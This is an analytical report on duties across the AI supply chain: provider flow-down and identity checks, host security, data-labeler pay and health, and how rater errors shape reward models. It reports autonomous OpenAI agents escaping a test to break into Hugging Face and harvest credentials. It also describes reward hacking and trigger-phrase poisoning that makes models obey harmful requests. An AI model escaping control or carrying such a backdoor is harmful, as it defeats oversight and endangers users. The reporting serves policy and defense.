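Flow-down clauses require a customer to apply a provider's rules to its own users. An older version of Anthropic's commercial terms requires a business customer to make "reasonable efforts" to hold its users to Anthropic's usage policy and to answer reasonable requests for information. A newer Anthropic contract for schools applies the policy to the customer and its users and adds restrictions by country. OpenAI can suspend an account that offers its services in a country it does not support.

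These clauses require a small software firm to write similar terms for its users and respond to complaints about them, which takes time. The firm may also lose its whole service because of one user. The clauses do not deter a proxy network that opened its accounts fraudulently, but they give the supplier clear grounds for closing those accounts.

**Identity checks.** In April 2025, OpenAI began letting organizations verify themselves for access to its most advanced models. According to the journalist Singh, one government ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, and not every organization would qualify. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, which gives verified security specialists more capable models, has stricter checks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals need a government ID, a know-your-customer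 check and, since September 2026, a login key stored in a physical device. The device makes an account harder to resell. Members without one keep ordinary access to ChatGPT, so the device requirement affects only the most sensitive capabilities.

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, and unauthorized resale can now trigger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out expired documents, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs. A refugee with only a temporary paper permit, or someone whose only current ID is on a phone, therefore cannot pass, even if their purpose is honest. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company cannot make exceptions to its process.

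People with valid documents can fail identity checks too. A developer complained in the forum thread *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)* that OpenAI had rejected their identity and offered no second attempt. EconoTimes describes a Claude user who passed a review on October 31 and lost the account after another on November 12, while other users with Chinese passports kept their access. These are individual complaints, and neither company has published figures showing how common such failures are.

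Account bans give a rough idea of the possible scale of mistakes. According to 袁, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, more than a tenth of those appealed. The number of wrongful bans was probably higher than 42,000, since some people with good grounds will not have appealed. It was probably much lower than 1.2 million, the total if the same share of all bans were wrong, because people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal.

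A supplier could reduce the harm by letting a university or employer vouch for someone without accepted documents, and by having a person review every rejection. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that even a perfect ID check identifies only who signed the contract, not which of a company's 40,000 employees is typing.

**Sharing signs of abuse.** A supplier that closes a proxy network's accounts can warn other suppliers, which helps them find the same network. The 2024 proposal encouraged this. In AGORA's copy of the text, a company seeking an exemption from the identity rules can strengthen its case by joining an industry group that shares data in privacy-preserving ways. But one supplier's mistake can get an honest customer banned everywhere. Suppliers should therefore treat a shared warning as a reason to investigate, not as proof, and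 pass on any corrections.

**Audit rights.** A contract can let the supplier, or an outside auditor, inspect a reseller's customer records. The auditor does not have to read every file. If 5% of a reseller's accounts have no verified owner, a random sample of 50 accounts will include at least one of them 92% of the time:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The sample is useful only if the reseller has not hidden any accounts. The auditor can check this by adding up the usage in the customer records and comparing it with the total the supplier billed. A gap means someone is using the service without appearing in those records.

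Audits are expensive for a small reseller, and they expose its customer list to a supplier that may want those customers for itself. An independent auditor who tells the supplier only whether the records pass avoids most of that exposure.

### What the Hugging Face break-in shows about a host's duties

A host also has a duty to protect its own platform, because an attacker who altered a popular model could reach everyone who downloaded it. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that caused the company's processing software to run the attacker's code. The agents then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

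On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion it had detected that week. It found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. It had not yet determined whether the attackers had reached customer data, but it promised to contact anyone affected and advised all users to replace their access tokens. It had already closed the entry point, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the break-in to the police.

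Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack. On July 21, OpenAI identified the attackers as its own agents, which had escaped from a test, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. The Center's main advice is to isolate any system that runs code, which is a long-standing practice. For a host, this means treating every uploaded file as hostile, because its business involves opening files from strangers. Now that Hugging Face has described the attack, other hosts can hardly claim that a similar one is unforeseeable, which matters in a negligence case.

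The law on notice is less complete. European privacy law generally gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. But an altered model may involve no personal data, and a company that downloaded it would still need to know. Hosts should promise in their terms to tell users promptly about any tampering, and should keep the download records needed to do so. Hugging Face's early, incomplete notice is a good example, because users could replace their tokens without waiting for the final findings.

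### Should hosts screen models?

The argument for screening models is that a host is the last company that can stop a dangerous one before it spreads, since deleting the page later does not affect the copies. The argument against is that hosts would be poor judges of which models are dangerous, because many skills, such as finding security flaws, help both attackers and defenders. Testing is also expensive, and a cautious host might reject work from small laboratories that cannot pay for it. Screening could also keep researchers from getting the flawed models they need to study.

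Hugging Face's investigation supports the second view. Its staff first gave the attack records to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on their own machines. It helped them analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company. If hosts had refused all models useful for hacking, the staff might not have had this option. Screening would not have prevented the attack, because the agents ran inside OpenAI. But Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. A program like Trusted Access could approve investigators before an emergency.

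The strength of the arguments depends on what a host screens for. Scanning uploads for hidden malicious code protects researchers and places almost no burden on them. Removing projects whose stated purpose is abuse is also reasonable, and Microsoft's code-hosting platform GitHub already prohibits projects designed to create sexual images of people without their consent. It is harder to decide what to do about general models that happen to be very capable.

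A host could require developers to publish safety test results before release, but only for the strongest new downloadable models. A university group publishing a small experimental model would be unaffected. The policy would not stop someone from modifying an approved model after downloading it. A developer that refused could also use another host, so every major host would need the same threshold. A public body would be a better choice to set it than companies that compete for uploads.

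## What do data-labeling contractors owe their workers?

A data-labeling contractor can harm its own workers before its errors reach a model. Like any buyer of labor, it owes them pay for all their work, reasonable safety, and a reason for any dismissal. Workers struggle to enforce these duties because many contractors treat them as self-employed and because another company usually sets the price and deadline.

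### From a few cents to $150 an hour

Some low-paid data labelers outline objects in photographs or mark the better of two answers. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn, describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Data labelers in Kenya often earn a few dollars a day, according to Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026).

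Professionals are the most expensive labelers, hired because a better model needs better-informed judges. A lawyer might write a hard question about a lease and a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the model's answer. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and more, and names Mercor, Surge, DataAnnotation, Micro1 and Scale AI's platform Outlier as the brokers between these professionals and the AI labs. The work is still insecure, and it also carries a legal risk. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, OpenAI has reportedly asked contract workers, through a partner called Handshake AI, to upload real files from past and current jobs. Those files may belong to an employer, which could sue the worker for sharing them. A labeling contractor should therefore accept only files that the worker has a right to share.

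Nobody has a reliable count of the workforce. The privacy group noyb says Outlier alone has more than 900,000 workers, but many people who sign up to a platform probably get little work from it. Dawn cites an estimate that the labeling market was worth $3.8 billion in 2024 and will pass $17 billion within five years.

Several companies may stand between the lab and the worker. Google, for example, buys ratings from GlobalLogic, which is owned by Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, so a rater may be paid by a company that has no contract with Google. Workers on labeling platforms often don't know who the client is. One American worker told researchers about labeling satellite images without learning what they were for. This secrecy protects unreleased products, but it also prevents workers from complaining to the client or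 refusing work on moral grounds.

### What the evidence shows

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors. Between April and July that year, they surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them at length. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

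| Condition | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage | $15 |
| Median paid hours per week | 29 |
| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Receive pay when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Receive no pay for qualification tests | 53% |
| Have experienced a suspension | 31% |
| Have no mental health support from the employer | 62% |
| Have a time limit on sensitive content | 1% |

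The researchers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances, and the union was organizing some of the workforce it studied. Some of the figures are also inconsistent, such as the share of independent contractors, which is 19% in one place and 23% in another. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the whole American workforce, but they are good evidence that unpaid waiting and unexplained suspensions are common at several large vendors.

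Evidence from Kenya concerns health more than pay. In December 2024, lawyers for 185 former Facebook moderators filed medical assessments with a court in Nairobi. The moderators had worked for Sama, a contractor that also labels data for AI companies. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had examined those who volunteered and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. The people he examined were all suing, he had no comparison group, and moderators see graphic material more often than most labelers do. Even so, a contractor could not attribute more than 140 cases among its workers to chance.

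*Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report by Germany's development agency GIZ, covers data work in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. It attributes the concentration of this work in poorer countries to a shortage of other jobs, high youth unemployment and weak safeguards. These conditions also make it risky for a worker to refuse a bad task.

### Pay and waiting time

A contractor should pay for all the time it controls. A worker with the survey's median hours and wage earns 29 × $15 = $435 a week. About a quarter of respondents also spent at least eight unpaid hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. If she spends eight, she works 37 hours and her pay falls to $11.76 an hour, below the 2025 minimum wage of $13.75 in Missouri, where one of the interviewees lives. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a similar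 finding for platform work, with 7.8 unpaid hours for every 14.8 paid ones.

Platforms can reply that people who are free to leave their laptops are not working. That is fair if workers are notified of new tasks and have time to respond, but not if the good tasks disappear within seconds or the contractor expects workers to be available, as 85% of respondents said theirs did.

Time limits can also cut pay. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a task could expire after an hour and pay nothing. A Telus rater might have five paid minutes to check a three-hour video. To discourage slow work, a contractor could pay for the time spent, up to a generous ceiling, and then talk to the worker about speed.

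Scale AI told AFP that it pays at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, cites a 2025 investigation in which Filipino workers who labeled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale reported pay below the legal minimum. Contractors could settle such disputes by publishing workers' median earnings per logged-in hour in each country, counting unpaid time.

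### Employee or freelancer?

American employees have a right to the minimum wage, overtime pay, injury insurance and protection from discrimination. Independent contractors generally have none of these rights. In the survey, independent contractors' median wage of $20.50 was close to that of full-time employees, but 56% of them received no pay for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees.

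Many workers want flexibility. Thirty-four percent of the respondents had a disability, and several said they could not manage a conventional job. In a comment published in Tech Policy Press's *Data Work Is Too Secretive*, Scale AI emphasizes that contributors choose when and how much they work. But employers can offer flexible hours too, and 45% of the respondents were part-time employees. Control over the work is a better test of whether someone should be an employee. A rater looks like an employee if she must follow the platform's guidelines, work against its timer and accept a price she cannot negotiate. A law professor who negotiates a fee for a few rubrics a month looks like a freelancer, and classifying her as an employee might only end the arrangement.

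### Disturbing material

Data labelers have to look at the material that a model should refuse to produce. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told AFP that labelers zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them. Michael Geoffrey Asia, another officer of the association, told Koebler that he spent eight hours a day annotating pornography and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress.

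Scale AI says it warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. Warning workers and letting them stop is the correct starting point, but the value of these protections depends on what happens to workers who use them. Among the survey's respondents who had to sign a consent form for sensitive content, most could refuse or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose the job if they refused. A Telus worker said there might be no tasks left after opting out.

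A contractor should guarantee equal pay on other work to anyone who opts out of disturbing content. It should also limit daily hours of exposure and pay for counseling by a qualified person, including after the project ends, since symptoms can appear late. Tahlia Kirk, who writes for Google through the contractor Accenture, proposed that workers spend at most six months to a year in such roles, then transfer at the same pay. Only 1% of the respondents had any time limit, although limits are among the cheapest protections.

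### Monitoring and the complaints against Outlier

On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, each on behalf of one Outlier worker, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead.

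The complaints make three allegations:

- While people worked, trackers linked to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook collected details about them. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, mentions up to 19 trackers and records of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris group that helped with the complaints, found that they could turn such a record into a video of the whole session.
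- Workers had to send identity documents and videos of their faces to a verification company called Persona, repeatedly and without explanation.
- Scale did not answer workers who asked for copies of their data.

noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) calls Outlier's surveillance a clear violation of the workers' rights. Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and says that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. It also says that the monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' secrets and keeps payments accurate, and that contributors turn on the screen-recording tool themselves. No regulator has ruled yet.

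Scale's documents weaken part of this defense. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examines an August 2026 notice about Outlier's screen monitoring, which captures the screen about once a minute on some projects. According to the notice, Scale's legal ground for the monitoring is "legitimate interests", not the worker's consent. That ground requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's privacy. Contributors can refuse, but then cannot do paid sessions on those projects.

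Of the three kinds of data collection, identity checks are the easiest for Scale to justify. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European Outlier accounts, which are valuable because pay varies by country. A platform that checks nobody cannot tell a client who wrote its medical answers. That justifies one check and an occasional repeat, with a reason given each time. Screen captures are defensible on confidential projects if the worker starts them and the company soon deletes them. Scale says it normally deletes images after seven days. Advertising trackers are the hardest to defend, because a contractor can verify labels without sending data to Facebook. Meta, which owns Facebook, holds 49% of Scale.

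### Suspension and removal

Nearly a third of the survey's respondents had experienced a suspension, and 88% of them were not paid during it. One Outlier worker lost access for three months for "violating community guidelines" and got only template replies from support. A manager who knew the worker eventually reversed the decision. AlgorithmWatch spoke to an Outlier worker in India who had earned $20 to $30 when the company suspended the account for an unspecified breach and paid none of it.

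When a platform suspends a worker or withholds pay, it should give a reason, such as "two people appear to be using this account." It can do this without explaining how it knows, which matters because platforms say that detailed reasons would teach scammers how to avoid detection, and the trade in accounts shows that scammers exist. The platform should also have a person review the decision on request and pay for accepted work unless it finds fraud. Outlier's screen-monitoring notice allows suspension or withheld pay after an automated detection, in severe cases based on a single image. A notification from a friend's phone or an open tab could look like cheating in one image, so a person should check the evidence before the worker loses any money.

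### Secrecy agreements and organizing

A contractor can reasonably use a confidentiality agreement to keep an unreleased model secret, but it should not use one to stop workers from discussing pay, injuries or dangerous instructions. Workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they wanted to speak publicly without fear of breaching their agreements. Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which had about 800 members in 2025, campaigns against the strictest confidentiality agreements. A Brazilian investigation cited by SOMO found that a platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action.

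Organizing has worked where workers could identify the client. After a campaign by the Alphabet Workers Union, raters of Google's search results won a raise in 2023 from as little as $10 an hour to $14. In 2024, Google Help workers employed by Accenture won a contract that bans software for monitoring keystrokes and mouse movements. Freelancers on anonymous projects don't know which client to press, and in many countries they have no legal right to bargain collectively.

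A secrecy agreement should therefore state that it does not cover pay, working conditions, health, or reports of danger to a regulator or the client's safety team. The contractor should also give workers a way to reach that team, even if the client's name stays secret. A sealed reporting form that the contractor forwards without reading would be enough.

### The law in Europe

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through digital platforms, including online work. If the facts show that a platform controls and directs a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise (Digital Policy Alert, *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status*, 2026). A platform that takes a screenshot of a worker's screen every minute will find it harder to prove that the worker is not an employee. Workers also gain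 the right to know about automated systems, to have a person review important decisions, and to contest those decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The directive restricts the personal data that platforms may collect and requires a person to decide on suspensions.

EU governments had until December 2, 2026, to turn the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted three countries that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on a Hungarian news report (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*).

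The delay matters because a worker generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until it becomes national law. Of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints, only Italy has reached that point. The complaints can proceed anyway, because the GDPR already applies directly in every member state. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expects most of the Czech draft to take effect on January 1, 2027. The draft would require platforms to register regardless of where they have their legal seat, which would include an American company like Scale.

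### The ILO's new convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work on June 12, 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026) binds only countries that ratify it, starting twelve months after the second ratification, so it cannot bind any country before June 2027.

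The ILO's platform work convention covers the self-employed as well as employees. A worker may leave a situation of imminent and serious danger without "undue consequences". In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, the labor lawyer De Stefano (2026), who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, applies this right to online workers who face harmful content. A platform could answer that a disturbing image is not an imminent danger. Workers can also ask for a written explanation of important automated decisions and a review of suspensions or withheld pay, with some human involvement.

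The convention is weaker on pay and on clients' duties. It guarantees the minimum wage only to employees, and governments need only consider extending it to others. The law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern the contract, which leaves room for exceptions. Governments must divide responsibility between platforms and any intermediaries that supply workers to them, but the convention sets no specific duties for the client that orders the work. An AI lab can therefore buy labels through Outlier without taking on duties under the convention.

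The definition of a platform also requires automated decision-making. A contractor that runs an office with human supervisors, as Sama does in Nairobi, may not count as a platform and may be subject to ordinary employment law.

### Kenyan courts and the client abroad

Kenya has no law specific to data annotation, so workers have relied on employment law and the constitution. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator employed by Sama, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over pay, working conditions and alleged union-busting. Kanyanya's assessments concern 185 moderators who sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta objected that it was a foreign company and not their employer.

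In June 2023, a judge provisionally treated Meta as the moderators' principal employer and Sama as its agent. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stay out of the Kenyan courts. These preliminary rulings allowed the workers to pursue Meta but did not decide whether it had broken the law. Even so, an AI lab that sends labeling to Nairobi through a contractor cannot assume that the contract will keep it out of court there.

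### Should the contractor or the lab pay?

The contractor is the obvious party to pay wages and prevent injury day to day, because it knows who the workers are, assigns their tasks and can see who is struggling. The lab chooses the material, sets the deadlines and the level of secrecy, and decides how much it will pay. Under the test of knowledge and power, each should be responsible for what it controls.

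Competition makes it hard for contractors to improve working conditions on their own. If a contractor paid its raters for eight hours of waiting on top of 29 hours of tasks, its wage bill would rise by 28%, and a rival that did not pay for waiting could underbid it. A manager told GlobalLogic's raters that they had to speed up or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the project. If the lab requires every bidder to pay for waiting time, contractors that comply will not be at a disadvantage.

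However, a higher contract price does not guarantee higher wages. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI's contracts with Sama for labeling violent and abusive text set a price of $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama said that the price also covered infrastructure, benefits and the pay of supervisors and quality checkers. Those are real costs, but the gap shows why a lab needs to specify the wage as well as the price. Flow-down clauses could require a minimum wage and paid waiting time at every level of subcontracting, and payroll audits could check compliance.

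AWU-CWA and TechEquity go further and want the tech companies to be joint employers, liable alongside their contractors and present at union negotiations. Germany's government is instead considering a rule that platforms must employ their workers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports such a rule for food delivery, where platforms use subcontractors. The rule would fit data labeling less well. It could remove staffing firms that supply workers to a platform, but the platform itself is often the lab's subcontractor, and the rule would not apply to the lab.

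Under joint liability, a lab that could owe wages to thousands of strangers might drop small contractors, hire only in a few rich countries or replace people with AI graders. Backup liability would reduce this risk because the lab would owe unpaid wages and treatment for injuries only if the contractor failed to pay. The lab should still be directly liable for harm caused by its own decisions, for example if it orders labeling of graphic material and sets a deadline that leaves no time for breaks. The OECD's guidance, under which a buyer that ignores a known harm may come to contribute to it, supports this division.

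### When bad conditions become a safety problem

Some working conditions endanger the model's users as well as the workers, most clearly rules that leave careful work unpaid. A rater with five paid minutes for a long essay has to guess or work unpaid. In adversarial testing, people try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix it. An Outlier worker described a two-hour task that paid nothing unless the model failed. That rule encourages testers to look for easy, familiar failures instead of rare ones that take patience to find. The developer may also never hear about the attacks the model resisted.

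Poor training is another case. Forty-six percent of the survey's respondents said that, at least several times a week, they received tasks they were not adequately trained for. One rater noticed that a model had wrongly recommended ginkgo for a movement disorder. A rater without the knowledge to catch the error, or the time to look it up, might have approved the answer. Secrecy agreements add to the danger when they stop raters who notice such errors from telling anyone outside the project. Low pay in one country can also lead people to rent accounts from another country, and then the developer does not know who is judging its model.

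Other working conditions are wrong even though they do not make the model less safe. A worker can develop post-traumatic stress after months of outlining wounds and still produce accurate data. Unpaid waiting happens before the task begins, and advertising trackers do not change the answers workers type.

A lab owes data labelers a proper wage even if it could get equally accurate data by paying them badly. Advocates sometimes argue that better conditions are worth paying for because they produce better AI. That may persuade a lab, but it protects workers only as long as good conditions are the cheapest way to get good labels. A lab could instead pay three people badly to label the same item and accept the majority answer, or use software to catch mistakes, and its data might be just as accurate.

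## How do labeling errors reach a model, and what can a contractor do about them?

A majority vote or a software check corrects some bad labels but not others. One rater's slip usually has little effect among thousands of other answers. But a mistake that many raters share, or that someone plants on purpose, can survive every stage of training and appear in the model's answers to users.

### From one rater's choice to the model's behavior

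Suppose the developer behind the pharmacy chatbot wants better medical answers. It tells its labeling contractor to have raters choose "the more helpful and accurate answer". The contractor shows a rater a question about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, along with two answers from the model. Answer A is long and fluent but wrongly describes the combination as harmless. Answer B is short and correctly says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so the customer should ask a pharmacist first. The rater, who has two minutes and no medical training, chooses A.

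The contractor records the choice as one line of preference data, "A beats B". The developer gathers many thousands of these lines and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The standard method assumes that a rater's choice depends on the gap between the two scores. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes the formula for this, known as Bradley–Terry, as the widely accepted model of human choice:

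P(A beats B) = e^(rA) / (e^(rA) + e^(rB))

Here rA and rB are the two scores, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. If B scores two points more than A, B has an 88% chance.

Training changes the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices more probable, and an improbable choice causes a bigger change. Suppose the model scores B two points above A. It then assigns an 88% chance to the correct label, "B beats A", and a 12% chance to the wrong one. The correct label pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.12, while the wrong label pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.88. It therefore takes about seven correct labels on similar pairs to cancel one wrong one.

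In the last stage, the main model writes many answers, and training reinforces the ones that the reward model scores highly. If raters often preferred long, confident answers, the chatbot learns to write them, even about medicines that the raters' examples never covered. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), this stage amplifies the reward model's errors. The result is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers.

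Random errors do less damage than this suggests. If raters swap 10% of their choices at random, B's 88% chance falls to about 80%, and its lead in score shrinks from 2 to about 1.4. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 84.3% to 80.4%, and it fell less on safety questions than on difficult conversations and reasoning.

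Average accuracy can hide changes in a reward model's preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the labels on 10% of the pairs in a public dataset. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a quality audit would probably miss, yet the reward model's preference flipped on 11% of pairs. Most of the flips must have cancelled out in the average. A reward model trained on pure noise ranked answers by length rather than at random.

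Errors that raters share are worse because more data does not average them out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some common ones: raters favor longer answers and fluent but wrong ones, and their standards drift over time. Its remedies include comparing answers of similar length, having experts check facts, and holding regular calibration exercises.

### What agreement between raters measures

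Contractors often measure quality by having several raters label the same items and calculating how often they agree. The plain percentage is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 answers as harmful, but only 2 of those answers are flagged by both. The raters agree on 84% of the answers, counting the 82 that neither flagged, but on only 2 of the 18 that at least one of them flagged.

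Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Two raters who each flagged 10% at random would both flag 1% of the answers and both pass 81%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

(0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these raters have little in common.

A contractor can also improve accuracy by having several raters label each item and using the majority label. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right when all three are right (51.2% of the time) or exactly two are (38.4%), for a total of 89.6%. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single rater at three times the cost. Raters who follow the same bad instructions, or share a preference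 for a confident tone, are closer to the second case.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, trained 33 graduate students for an hour, then had two of them judge each of 720 items from real preference data. The two made the same choice 59% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.43 for which answer was better and by how much. Kappa was similar, at 0.48, when the students scored each answer separately. But different items were hard in the two formats, and students matched their own earlier choices only about 60% of the time. The researchers kept the instructions vague to encourage different views, so a commercial project with detailed rules should get higher agreement.

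Dropping the 10% to 13% of items with the widest disagreement raised kappa to about 0.7. This is an easy way to make a dataset look better, but it may remove the difficult cases that a safety team needs. A contractor that drops disputed items should tell the client how many and which ones.

### Do raters have the preferences they report?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels record no preference at all. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another, a person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of requests with the same meaning, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

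The researchers' appendix indicates that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for about 11% of prompts, rather than the 18.6% in their best-known result. They repeatedly drew five raters from a dataset of 150 prompts and took the majority view. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, 17 verdicts changed, or 11.3%. When they drew only from the less consistent half, 11 changed. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

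Even that figure probably overstates the effect on ordinary data. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the *PluriHarms* dataset to study disagreement and took 84% of its prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can change the verdict. Their measure of consistency is also flawed. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random prompts. Prompts on one theme range from mild to severe, so a careful rater's scores should vary, yet someone who gave every self-harm prompt a 90 would count as very consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

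The evidence from repeated and reworded items is stronger because it doesn't depend on that measure. The most useful finding for a contractor is that age, politics, education and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so screening raters by profile will not solve the problem. Whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model remains untested, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

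### Chatbots, haste and strain

Some raters use a chatbot to do their work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who hire online workers, and 60% of those with more than five years' experience had seen this happen. Less experienced researchers reported it less often, perhaps because they did not notice it. Of the 44 who described how they spotted it, only 5 had used automated detectors, none of which is reliable in all cases. Some researchers disable copying and pasting, but workers can get around this by retyping the text or using a second device.

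*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes more thorough precautions for a study of posts about well-being. The researchers banned AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who copied text from an item. They also hid three attention checks in each batch of 30 posts and discarded the work of anyone who failed two. They do not expect these steps to stop all AI use.

Raters' use of chatbots also undermines the usual quality measures. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with one another more than people did. If a third of a contractor's raters consult the same chatbot without disclosing it, kappa may rise while the client gets fewer human judgments. The raters' errors also stop being independent, which makes majority votes much less useful. An unexplained jump in agreement is therefore a reason to investigate.

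Some evidence suggests that time pressure leads to labeling errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked labels suggested by AI. Those who spent more time overall were more accurate and corrected more errors, though they also wrongly changed more labels that were already right. The researchers did not assign the time people took, so careful people may simply have worked more slowly. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation research, found that strict time limits reduce performance and that long sessions without breaks cause fatigue. A flat price per item rewards speed. The review recommends hourly rates based on how long the work actually takes, with more pay for harder items.

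The effect of psychological strain is less certain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters exposed to violent material under pressure may judge differently, but says direct evidence from preference rating is still limited. A contractor could test this by comparing raters' answers to the same items at the start and end of a shift.

### Labels that someone plants on purpose

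Deliberate tampering, or data poisoning, can work with very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of different sizes on text containing a small number of malicious documents, designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever it met a particular phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every size, even when they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

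Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the hidden phrase made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. A lab's ordinary tests would not reveal this, because the model behaves normally without the phrase. They mention outside contractors as a route for attackers but note that little is known about how practical that route would be. Their largest model was also much smaller than frontier models, and further training on clean data weakened the planted behavior.

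Preference data looks similarly vulnerable. *SAFER* (2025) summarizes experiments in which corrupting 0.3% to 0.5% of the preference data was enough to manipulate a model. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that is 300 to 500 labels. One person spending two minutes on each could produce 500 in about 17 hours.

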